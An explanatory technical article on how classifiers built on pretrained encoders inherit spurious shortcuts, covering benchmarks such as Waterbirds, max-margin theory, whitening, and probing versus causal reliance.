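# How Linear Probes and Fine-Tuned Classifiers Inherit Shortcuts from Pretrained Encoders

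## What it means for a classifier to inherit a shortcut

A shortcut is an input feature that correlates with the correct label in a dataset but doesn't determine it. Photographs of ducks usually contain water, so a bird classifier can score well by responding to water, but it will then fail on a duck in a meadow. Researchers also call such a feature spurious, and they call a feature core if it determines the label even when conditions change, as the bird's shape does. A classifier can learn a shortcut from its own training data or inherit one from the pretrained network it is built on. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) call this inheritance bias transfer.

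People usually build a classifier on top of an existing network. An organisation first trains a large network on a broad collection of data (the source data), such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet. This step is called pretraining. People then reuse the part of the network called the encoder, or backbone, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called the representation. Someone who wants to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds and has a few hundred photographs (the target data) can start from that encoder instead of training a network from scratch.

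Builders usually turn a pretrained encoder into a classifier in one of two ways. In a linear probe, also known as fixed-feature transfer, the encoder stays frozen. The builder computes the representation h of each photograph and fits only a list of weights w and a constant b, so that the score w·h + b is positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. In full fine-tuning, the builder adds the same kind of linear layer but also trains every weight in the encoder.

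Suppose an encoder reduces each photograph to two numbers. Bird shape is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Background is +5 for water and −5 for land, because this encoder responds strongly to water. Suppose also that a fitted linear probe has weights of 0.5 for shape and 0.3 for background, with b = 0. A waterbird on water scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the probe correctly labels it a waterbird. A landbird on water scores −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the probe wrongly labels it a waterbird too. Changing the background moves the score by 3, and changing the bird moves it by 1.

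That movement of 3 is the classifier's reliance on the background, meaning how much the output changes when the spurious feature changes and the core feature does not. For a linear probe with weights w on an encoder f, it equals w·(f(bird on water) − f(same bird on land)). Inheritance is narrower. It is the reliance that would be absent or weaker if the encoder had been pretrained differently, so examining one classifier alone is not enough to detect it.

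### Encoded, readable, relied upon

An encoder may encode the background, a linear classifier may be able to read the background out, and the bird classifier may rely on it. These are three separate claims, but people often treat evidence for one as if it settled another. The word "probe" adds to the confusion because it has two uses. Practitioners fit a linear probe to perform a task, such as classifying birds, while interpretability researchers fit one to test whether a representation encodes some property.

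A diagnostic probe that accurately predicts "water" or "land" shows that the background can be read from the encoder's representations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) explains that the probe's accuracy does not indicate whether the original model uses the property, because the researcher trains the probe separately. He also notes that probes recover a good deal of information from encoders with random weights. Reading the background from a pretrained encoder is therefore weak evidence that pretraining put it there. A failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that it may be present in a form that a linear readout cannot recover.

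Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from context, relies on the properties a probe can read from its representations. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property, erased the direction it had found from the representation, and repeated this until no linear classifier did much better than guessing the most common value. Then they passed the edited representation to BERT's word-prediction layer. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing that property barely changed word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Erasing coarse parts of speech, which a probe predicted with 92% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across six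 properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property hurt word prediction. The experiment tests only whether BERT uses a property after the point of erasure, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Later work also finds differences between the features a probe uses and those the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyzed a true/false probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that both the probe and the model weighted heavily flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, while removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects. Probes recover little about the count from some parts of the middle layers, but replacing the values there with those from another image changes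 the model's answer.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, offers a useful scale for signals in a model's representations. A signal is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from data like the probe's training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone edits the inputs. It is steerable if the model uses it in its decisions, and only steerability counts as reliance.

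A bird classifier that is itself a linear probe can consistently use the background only if a linear readout can recover it from the frozen representation. How much the classifier then relies on the background depends on its fitted weights. Full fine-tuning loosens this limit because it changes the representation, which can make a feature easier or harder to recover linearly.

### Where reliance comes from

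In the expression for reliance above, the encoder determines how far the representation moves when the background changes, and the target data and fitting rule determine the weights w. Reliance can therefore come from any of these three sources, and separating them requires a comparison that changes one while holding the other two fixed.

To isolate the encoder's effect, an experimenter fits the same classifier to the same target photographs twice, using one encoder pretrained with the suspect association and one pretrained without it. Salman and colleagues did this with ImageNet encoders, pretraining some on data in which a portion of the dog pictures had a yellow square. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one network to classify faces by gender and others to recognise hats, fringes or chubbiness, then fine-tuned all of them on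 the same new tasks.

Researchers often have no otherwise identical encoder without the shortcut, so they compare the pretrained model with one trained from scratch on the target data. This comparison is less precise because pretraining changes far more than one association. In two tasks that Wang and Russakovsky examined closely, the model trained from scratch showed less gender bias than the pretrained ones until the target data grew large, but it was also less accurate, and a weak classifier can look fair because it has learned little.

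Comparing a biased target set with a balanced one isolates the effect of the target data, but a set can be balanced because the shortcut is absent or because it is equally common in every class. If every target photograph shows a bird on grass, water has no correlation with the label, but training also gives the classifier no reason to reduce a weight on water. If half the photographs of each kind of bird show it on water, a classifier that relies on water makes mistakes during training, which fitting will tend to correct. Salman and colleagues treat target data without the mark and target data with the mark spread evenly across the classes as separate conditions.

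The fitting rule is the easiest to overlook. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) kept the representation and data fixed and changed only a preprocessing step. Whitening rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. This removes the advantage that large-scale features have under the max-margin rule, which roughly means choosing the smallest weights that separate the classes. On the bird benchmark described below, whitening alone raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. However, they had already fine-tuned the encoder on those birds, so the gain shows what the fitting rule contributes but not how much of the reliance on the shortcut came from pretraining.

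The sources also interact. Suppose a biased target set produces a gap between backgrounds of 25 points on a water-heavy encoder and 10 points on a clean one, while a balanced target set produces gaps of 4 and 2 points. For the same pair of encoders, inheritance is then 15 points with the biased set and 2 with the balanced set, so a figure for inheritance is hard to interpret without knowing the target data.

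### How researchers measure it

Take a bird classifier and 1,000 invented test photographs:

| Photographs | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | 240 | 235 | 98% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 20 | 12 | 60% |

In this invented example, average accuracy is 97.2%, and worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the classifier does worst, is 60%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports similar figures for an ImageNet network fine-tuned on such a task, with 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. That network classified every training photograph correctly, including the exceptions to the shortcut, so the failure appeared only on new pictures. Worst-group accuracy measures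 reliance on the shortcut only indirectly, since a group can also do badly because it is small or because its birds are hard to tell apart.

The difference in false positive rates is how much more often a classifier wrongly assigns a label in one group than in another. In the table, the classifier wrongly labels 8 of the 40 landbirds on water (20%) and 7 of the 700 on land (1%) as waterbirds, a difference of 19 percentage points. Wang and Russakovsky use this measure to compare women and men, for example on how often a model wrongly reports bags under the eyes. Because the groups contain different pictures, other differences between them can also affect the measure.

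Other measures edit the picture itself, which brings them closer to the definition of reliance. Salman and colleagues define the attack success rate, a term from security research, as the probability that a correctly classified image becomes wrong once someone adds a mark to it:

ASR = Pr[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y]

Here C is the classifier, x the image, y its true label and T the operation that adds the mark. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and adding a yellow square makes it misclassify 180 of those 900, the rate is 20%. The 100 images it already got wrong do not count. The square hides part of the picture, so it will cause some errors in any network. If a classifier on a clean encoder has a rate of 5%, only the remaining 15 percentage points count towards inheritance.

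Measuring the shift in predictions doesn't require true labels. The experimenter applies an edit to every image and records how the distribution of predicted classes changes. If a classifier labels 5 of 100 landbirds as waterbirds, and 35 after the experimenter pastes a lake behind each bird, the shift is 30 percentage points. Because the measure shows which classes gain predictions, it can distinguish an edit that pulls predictions towards one class from an edit that only makes the images harder to classify.

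### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from the same few datasets. One is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds from one photograph collection onto backgrounds from another. In the training set of 4,795 images, about 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so only 56 images show waterbirds on land. The test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds.

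CelebA is a collection of celebrity face images labelled with attributes such as hair colour. The standard task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

For each pair of sentences in MultiNLI, the classifier must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "no" and "never" in the second sentence correlate with contradiction. The three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups. The smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

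The background in Waterbirds is spurious by construction. Negation in MultiNLI is less clearly spurious, because it often affects whether two sentences contradict each other. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why whitening made no significant difference on that dataset. Researchers also use CelebA for several other tasks, such as judging age, so different results on CelebA may not be comparable.

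### What each kind of evidence can establish

If we make assumptions about the representation, we can prove exactly when a fitting rule will favour a shortcut. Holstege and colleagues, for example, prove their result for data with one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and many random ones. Whether a real encoder's representation resembles such data has to be measured.

Planted-feature experiments give the strongest causal evidence. The experimenters decide what goes into the pretraining data, so a difference between the resulting classifiers must come from that data or from chance variation between training runs. However, these experiments are less realistic, since a bright square in a corner may behave differently from a shortcut that an encoder learned from millions of ordinary photographs.

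Comparisons between existing encoders, or between linear probing and full fine-tuning, use models that people deploy and can rank them on a common task. But two released encoders usually differ in architecture, data and training objective, so a ranking does not show which of these caused the difference in results.

Studying a released model can show that reliance on a shortcut exists outside the laboratory, but tracing it to pretraining requires a comparison. Salman and colleagues overlaid a chain-link pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, none of them a fence. Classifiers built on an ordinary ImageNet encoder shifted their predictions heavily towards one class, while classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not. Pretraining is the likely origin because ImageNet has a chain-link fence class, but the comparison did not include an encoder pretrained without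 the fences, which could have confirmed it.

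## Why a linear classifier on frozen features prefers strong spurious directions

When a builder freezes the encoder, training fits only the weights of the linear classifier, and the training labels often do not determine them. Suppose the encoder turns each photograph into 2,000 numbers and the builder has 500 labelled birds. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, points out that when there are more dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions can classify every training example correctly. Some of these directions depend mostly on the bird and others mostly on the background, and the fitting rule determines which one the classifier uses.

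### The direction that gradient descent finds

People usually fit a linear probe by logistic regression. Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let x be the representation, and let w be the probe's weights. The margin of a training example is y(w·x). It is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly, and it grows as the score w·x moves further onto the correct side of zero. Logistic regression adjusts w to reduce the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)), a loss that shrinks as margins grow but never reaches zero.

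The data are linearly separable if some set of weights gives every training example a positive margin. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best, and training makes them grow without limit. The classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of w, however, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where that direction ends up. They proved that gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, converges to the direction that solves this problem:

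minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the solution is the max-margin classifier. The logistic loss has no term that penalizes large weights. Training still favors this classifier because an example's influence on the next step shrinks roughly as e^(−margin), so late in training only the examples with the smallest margins still move the weights. A direction built from those examples alone satisfies the conditions that define the max-margin classifier.

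The theorem holds for every linearly separable dataset and any starting weights, provided the steps are small enough. It is specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, changes which direction the weights converge to. Convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. After t steps the loss is proportional to 1/t, but for almost every dataset the distance from the max-margin direction is proportional to 1/log t. A probe with a negligible loss may therefore still be some distance from the max-margin classifier.

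Researchers usually regard this preference as a benefit because classifiers with large margins tend to do well on new examples. The standard argument for this applies when new examples come from the same distribution as the training set, so it doesn't guarantee high accuracy on a group of birds that was rare in training and becomes common later.

### How variance lowers the cost of a feature

The max-margin problem favours directions in which the representation varies a lot, even though variance doesn't appear in it explicitly. Holstege and colleagues show this with a change of coordinates. They centre the data and find the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions along which the data's coordinates are uncorrelated. The variance along direction k is λ_k, an example's position along it is x_k, and the classifier's weight on it is w_k.

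Whitening divides each position by its standard deviation:

z_k = x_k / √λ_k

To keep the classifier's scores the same, the weights have to change in the opposite way:

v_k = √λ_k · w_k

Each product v_k·z_k then equals w_k·x_k, so every margin stays as it was. The sum of squared weights, however, becomes the sum of v_k²/λ_k, and the max-margin problem takes this form:

minimise Σ v_k²/λ_k subject to y_i(v·z_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

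v_k measures how much the classifier uses direction k, in units of that direction's typical variation, and the penalty for using it is divided by the variance. In the earlier encoder, the bird shape is ±1 and the background is ±5. If the two vary independently, their variances are 1 and 25, so moving the score by a given amount through the background incurs one twenty-fifth of the penalty of doing so through the shape.

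Most builders also add an L2 penalty, τ‖w‖², to the loss. In whitened coordinates this becomes τ Σ v_k²/λ_k, which favours high-variance directions in the same way. As τ approaches zero on separable data, the penalised solution approaches the max-margin direction, but the penalty favours high-variance directions at any fixed positive τ and doesn't require separable data.

### A worked example

A classifier can use a strong background feature with only a small weight, but that alone does not make it do so. Suppose the representation contains only shape and background, and the training set includes all four combinations. Let a be shape's contribution to the correct score, and s be background's contribution when it agrees with the label. Birds on their usual background have a margin of a + s, and birds on the other background have a margin of a − s. Both margins must be at least 1, so any positive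 s forces a above 1. The solution with the smallest weight norm is therefore a = 1 and s = 0, however strong the background is and however rare the exceptions are. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses this four-point case to show that a correlation in the data doesn't by itself explain why classifiers rely on shortcuts.

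Real representations contain many other features, which give the classifier another way to fit the exceptions. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, half from each class. The core feature is +1 or −1 and always agrees with the label. The spurious feature is +g or −g and agrees with the label in all but 20 examples. Each example also has its own noise coordinate, which is 20 for that example and 0 for all others, and represents details found only in that photograph.

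The core feature needs a weight of a to contribute a, which costs a². The spurious feature needs a weight of only s/g to contribute s, which costs s²/g². Each example must make up the rest of its margin from its private coordinate. An agreeing example is short by 1 − a − s and a disagreeing one by 1 − a + s. Because the coordinate has size 20, making up a shortfall of r takes a weight of r/20 and costs r²/400. The max-margin classifier therefore minimises

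a² + s²/g² + [980(1 − a − s)² + 20(1 − a + s)²]/400

Two extreme solutions show how g matters. A classifier that uses only the core feature has a = 1, fits every example without using noise, and has a squared weight norm of 1. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature has s = 1, which fits the 980 agreeing examples and contributes 1/g² to the squared norm. It must use noise to make up a shortfall of 2 on each of the 20 exceptions, which adds 20 × 4/400 = 0.2. With g = 1 its squared norm is 1.2, so the core solution has the smaller norm, but with g = 5 it is only 0.24, so the spurious solution does.

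The true minimum mixes both features. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 3.5a + 2.4s = 2.5 and 2.4a + (2.5 + 1/g²)s = 2.4, with these solutions:

| | g = 1 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the core feature (a) | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Contribution of the spurious feature (s) | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Score of a new agreeing example (a + s) | +0.83 | +0.96 |
| Score of a new disagreeing example (a − s) | +0.09 | −0.58 |
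| Change in score when the spurious feature flips (2s) | 0.74 | 1.53 |

A positive score means a correct answer. The classifier gives no weight to a new example's private details, so only a and s count. At g = 1 the classifier still gets a new disagreeing example right, though barely, but at g = 5 it gets the example wrong. The switch happens at g ≈ 1.14, where the spurious feature is only slightly stronger than the core feature.

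Both classifiers fit all 1,000 training examples, with the same labels, number of exceptions and fitting rule. They differ only in the scale that the encoder gave the spurious feature. If one encoder produces g = 5 and a differently pretrained one produces g = 1, about 0.79 of the 1.53 in the last row is inherited from the encoder.

An ordinary test set with the same 98-to-2 mixture would hardly reveal the problem, because the classifier with g = 5 is right 98% of the time. Relying on the spurious feature can even improve performance on such data. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a trade-off between a regression model's reliance on a spurious feature and its loss on test data from the training distribution.

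The result also depends on the number of exceptions. With 10,000 examples in the same proportions and g still at 5, there are 200 exceptions to fit through private details, and a new disagreeing example scores +0.35. A strong spurious feature does the most damage when there are few exceptions and the representation has ample capacity to fit each one individually.

### Memorising the exceptions

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, a follow-up to the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that the max-margin rule favours the solution with the least memorisation. By memorisation they mean fitting an example through details unique to it. Their mathematical model resembles the worked example, except that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature instead of larger. A classifier that uses the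 core feature must memorise some fraction of all the training examples, whereas one that uses the spurious feature must memorise only the exceptions. The squared size of the weights grows with the whole training set in the first case and with the number of exceptions in the second, so when exceptions are rare, using the spurious feature requires smaller weights.

Their theorem covers an extreme case, in which the spurious feature disagrees with the label in at most one of every 2,001 examples. With enough noise coordinates, the max-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. Without noise coordinates, a classifier that gives each group equal total weight in training can keep its error on the worst group below one quarter.

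Their simulations show the same pattern in less extreme data. The simulations used 3,000 examples, 10% of them exceptions, and the core feature had 100 times the noise variance of the spurious one. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the exceptions were as common as the other examples, larger models did better than smaller ones.

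Sagawa and colleagues also tested a linear classifier on a frozen encoder. They passed the Waterbirds photographs through a pretrained ResNet-18, a small image network, and expanded its fixed representation into as many as 10,000 random features. They then fitted logistic regression to these features, weighting each group equally. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 random features. Every model large enough to fit the training set perfectly had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, although average error fell as features were added. This result supports the memorisation account in a setting close to ordinary linear probing. The experiment doesn't test the discount for variance, because it varied the number of features and not the strength of the background.

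Giving the exceptions more weight does not help once the classifier can fit every training example. The max-margin problem requires a margin of at least 1 on each example, whatever its weight in the loss, so reweighting leaves the solution unchanged. Removing examples does change it. If the builder in the worked example keeps the 20 exceptions and only 20 of the agreeing examples, the solution has s = 0 for any g. On Waterbirds, large models trained on a balanced subset with 4.6% of the data matched or beat the best small models trained on all of it. Retraining only the last layer of a network on balanced data uses the same idea.

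A strong L2 penalty still favours high-variance directions, but it also discourages memorisation, so the classifier may leave some examples unfitted. Sagawa and colleagues found that when groups were weighted equally, a stronger penalty lowered large models' worst-group error but raised their average error.

### When the core feature is perfect

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a linear classifier can prefer a shortcut even when the core feature is noiseless and the representation has no more dimensions than there are examples. In their setup, the core feature determines the label exactly, while the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time but is larger by a factor B. The remaining coordinates are random noise shared by all the examples.

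In one experiment with B set to 10, a linear classifier with 300 weights classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it did not. Because the classifier had fewer weights than training examples, it could not use a separate coordinate to memorise each exception and had to memorise them in another way.

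Suppose the classifier's noise weights are a scaled sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each exception's noise vector is part of this sum, so the exception's margin rises in proportion to the number of dimensions d. Any other example's noise is unrelated to the sum, so its margin shifts up or down by an amount that grows only as √d. With enough dimensions, the classifier can therefore correct the exceptions without misclassifying the other examples.

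Their theorem covers k exceptions among n examples, where k is below n/10, d is at least a constant times k·log(3n), and B exceeds a constant times √(d/k). For large enough n, the max-margin classifier then almost certainly depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature, and it gets at most half of new exceptions right.

Puli and colleagues argue that the problem arises because the max-margin rule sets a minimum margin but lets margins differ between examples. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature gives every example the same margin. They prove that in their model, when there are fewer dimensions than examples, any linear classifier with the same positive margin on every training example must use only the core feature. They therefore designed loss functions that penalise margins above a threshold as well as those below it. These losses reduced shortcut learning on several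 image and language tasks without labels for the shortcut.

The restriction on dimensions matters because equal margins point to the core feature only if the classifier can't achieve them by memorising. In the worked example, 1,000 private coordinates make up for each shortfall, so every training example has a margin of exactly 1, but with g = 5 the classifier still fails on new exceptions.

### Geometric and statistical skew

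Nagarajan and colleagues derive the same preference without making the spurious feature large or adding noise coordinates. They study tasks that ought to be easy, because the core features determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and testing. The spurious feature takes only two values, is independent of the core features given the label, and has its own coordinate.

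Their argument starts from an observation about real images. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to random features of handwritten digits, the weights had to grow as the training set grew. They found a similar result on CIFAR-10. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare and difficult examples, but they assume the growth rather than prove it.

Suppose a classifier needs weights of size W_all to separate the whole training set with core features alone, and weights of size W_min to separate only the exceptions, meaning the examples whose background doesn't match their label. W_min is much smaller because there are few exceptions. The classifier can use the background for the majority and small core weights for the exceptions, which requires smaller weights overall than classifying every example by its core features. "Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution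 Generalization" calls the gap between W_all and W_min a geometric skew.

For a spurious feature of ±1 they prove, with r = W_min/W_all, that

1 − 2√r ≤ spurious weight ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the feature then moves the score by at least 1.2, which is enough to reverse the decision on an example with a margin of 1. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. As the correlation strengthens, there are fewer exceptions, so r shrinks and the classifier relies more on the spurious feature. The theorem explains why reliance varies with the strength of the correlation, which the four-point case could not.

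Statistical skew affects classifiers that stop training before they reach the max-margin direction. In the four-point case, that direction gives the background zero weight, but the classifier still puts weight on the background during training. With a shape of ±1, a background of ±5 and 98% agreement, the first step from zero weights changes the shape weight by 1 unit and the background weight by 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 units. The shape then contributes 1 to the score and the background contributes 24, because each weight is multiplied by the size of its feature. Later steps correct this, but they become smaller as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, multiplied by a factor that increases with the correlation.

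To separate this effect from geometry, they built a dataset in which the spurious feature agreed with the label in half the images, then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new constraints, so they leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, but networks trained on the copied set still relied more on the spurious feature, for both digits and CIFAR-10. These experiments trained whole networks, whereas the theorem concerns linear classifiers. For a linear probe, this suggests that a short training run can produce reliance on the spurious feature that a longer run would slowly remove.

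### A lemma about probes

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a more general result with a weaker conclusion. They assume that the representation is frozen, that core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates, and that the core features alone separate the data. They then consider the training examples with the smallest margin under the max-margin classifier that uses only the core features. If the spurious features can also separate the labels of these examples, the max-margin classifier on the full representation gives the spurious features non-zero weight.

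The proof moves a little weight onto the spurious features. This increases the margin of every example that had the smallest margin, and the other examples had larger margins to begin with, so the smallest margin in the set increases. The lemma doesn't apply to the four-point case because all its examples, including the exceptions, have the same margin under the core feature, and the background can't separate them all correctly.

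Unlike the analysis of geometric skew, the lemma allows spurious features with many values, doesn't require them to be independent of the core features, and doesn't assume that weights grow with the dataset. But it proves only that the spurious weight is nonzero, even when a core feature predicts the label perfectly. It doesn't establish how much harm that weight does, and the weight might be too small to change any prediction.

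The result also applies to diagnostic probes. A probe trained to predict "water" or "land" from a representation may give some weight to bird shape, because shape and background are correlated in its training data. If it does, erasing the direction it found also removes some information about shape. Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained not to use a particular concept, so erasing that concept should not have affected them. On an artificial text task, repeated erasure eventually reduced their accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing. On MultiNLI, accuracy also fell to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the probe's data.

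This weakens the evidence from amnesic probing, the method Elazar and colleagues used to test whether BERT relies on grammatical properties. Accuracy may drop after erasure partly because erasure also removes correlated information that BERT uses. Their comparison with random directions does not rule this out, since a random direction is unlikely to carry that information.

### Whitening as a test of the mechanism

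If the discount for variance causes part of the reliance, removing the discount should reduce that reliance. Fitting the probe to whitened data removes the discount, because the classifier then minimises the plain sum of v_k². Holstege and colleagues show that this is the same as minimising the sum of squared margins while keeping each margin at 1 or above. Whitening therefore penalises unnecessarily large margins, which links it to the uniform margins of Puli and colleagues. In a version of Puli and colleagues' model with fewer dimensions than examples, the whitened max-margin classifier uses only the core feature.

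When there are more dimensions than examples, whitening leaves some reliance on the spurious feature, but in the limit of a very large training set, that feature's scale no longer matters. If the core and spurious features each have a noise variance of 0.01 and the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, the formulas of Holstege and colleagues give contributions of about 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the spurious one. Making the spurious feature larger reduces its weight in proportion, so its contribution stays the same.

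Whitening would not fix the worked example, however. When the dimensions outnumber the examples, it returns the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of exactly 1, and the classifier with g = 5 already has those weights. The limit avoids this problem because the number of examples grows while the noise in each one stays the same size, which makes memorisation harder. Whitening is also difficult in practice when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples, because some directions then have almost no variance in the training data, and dividing by that variance inflates noise. For their main tests, Holstege and colleagues used a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the measured variances before whitening.

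On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which scales each coordinate to unit variance but leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. Worst-group accuracy also rose significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

They also checked whether the classifiers changed as the theory predicts. For each one, they divided the variance of its scores by its squared weights, a ratio that is high when the classifier uses high-variance directions. Without preprocessing, the classifiers lined up with the highest-variance directions, and after whitening they used directions with much less variance. Whitening removed the preference for variance in every case, but it made the classifier more robust only on the two image tasks, while worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same.

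The encoders were fine-tuned substantially before these tests, with 50 passes through the birds or faces for an ImageNet ResNet-50 and five through the sentence pairs for BERT. The appendix adds two newer encoders, a vision transformer pretrained with the self-supervised method DINO and the language model DeBERTa-v3-base. The results were similar, except that standardisation worked about as well as whitening on CelebA. These encoders were also fine-tuned on the benchmarks, so none of the experiments measures how whitening affects a probe on an encoder as its developers released it.

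High-variance directions need not be spurious. An encoder might respond more strongly to the bird than to its surroundings, and whitening would then remove the core feature's advantage. Holstege and colleagues accept this limitation, but they cite earlier arguments that spurious features tend to be the simple, high-variance ones, and they point to the method's gains on the image benchmarks. For MultiNLI, they add that negation is relevant to the task and may not be simple in this sense.

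The answer from Holstege and colleagues makes whitening a reasonable default to try on image tasks, but a builder can't know in advance whether it will help. That depends on whether the encoder gives the shortcut more variance than the core feature, which whitening can't reveal because it uses no labels. They also acknowledge that whitening doesn't address other causes of reliance on shortcuts, and cite the analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues, in which a classifier can rely on a spurious feature that has no advantage in scale.

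## What theory predicts when the encoder is trained as well

Full fine-tuning starts from the encoder's pretrained weights and changes some of them to fit the target data. A shortcut from pretraining can survive in whatever this training leaves unchanged. Researchers have worked out when this happens for linear networks and a few small nonlinear ones. Their results are exact for those models but only a guide to real encoders.

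### Directions the target data never show

Salman and colleagues start with the simplest case, a single linear classifier trained on source data and then trained further on target data. For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, each step of gradient descent on a target example x_i with label y_i changes the weights w by a multiple of

(σ(w·x_i) − y_i) x_i

where σ converts a score into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, so the step moves w along x_i. However long training lasts, the total change in w is a weighted sum of target inputs. If a direction u is perpendicular to all of those inputs, w·u keeps its pretrained value. Such directions always exist when there are fewer target examples than dimensions.

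Suppose a photograph has two coordinates, shape and background. Shape is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Background is +1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for a blank studio backdrop. Pretraining has left a weight of 0.5 on shape and 1.5 on background, with the constant b at 0. The builder trains on equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, using squared loss to push their scores towards +1 and −1 respectively.

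If every target photograph has a blank backdrop, only the shape weight moves. It rises to 1, and the classifier is perfect on studio photographs. But a landbird on water scores −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, so the classifier calls it a waterbird. Other target sets give other results:

| Target photographs | Final shape weight | Final background weight | Reliance on background | Reliance if training starts from zero weights |
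|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank backdrops | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| All birds on land | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Half of each kind on water, half on land | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on water, landbirds on land | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The difference between the last two columns is inheritance. When all the birds are on land, the background is the same in every photograph but still present, so training can reduce its weight. The weight stops falling at 0.75, because b has risen to 0.75 by then and the two cancel on every target photograph. In the last row, shape and background always agree, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. Training lowers each by 0.5, which leaves the classifier using only the background.

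The result in the third row depends on training for long enough. If only 2% of the photographs have a background, split evenly, and the rest have blank backdrops, the background weight shrinks 50 times more slowly than the shape weight approaches its final value. By the time the shape weight is within 0.01 of that value, the background weight has shrunk by less than 8%.

An L2 penalty on the weights changes these results, because it shrinks every weight, including those on features that the target data never show.

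### Why a new classifier can inherit the shortcut too

The argument above assumes that training starts from the source classifier's weights. But the new task usually has different classes, so practitioners discard that classifier and fit a new one to the representation. If the new weights start at zero, the weight stays at zero along any direction absent from the target representations. Yet Salman and colleagues found that a planted yellow square also affects new linear probes, so the shortcut must reach them some other way.

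A new classifier can become sensitive to a cue through the encoder, even if no target photograph contains that cue. Suppose the encoder is linear and turns an input x into Bx, and the new classifier has weights v. Adding a cue u to the input changes the score by v·Bu, which can be large if the encoder maps u onto a feature that the new task uses.

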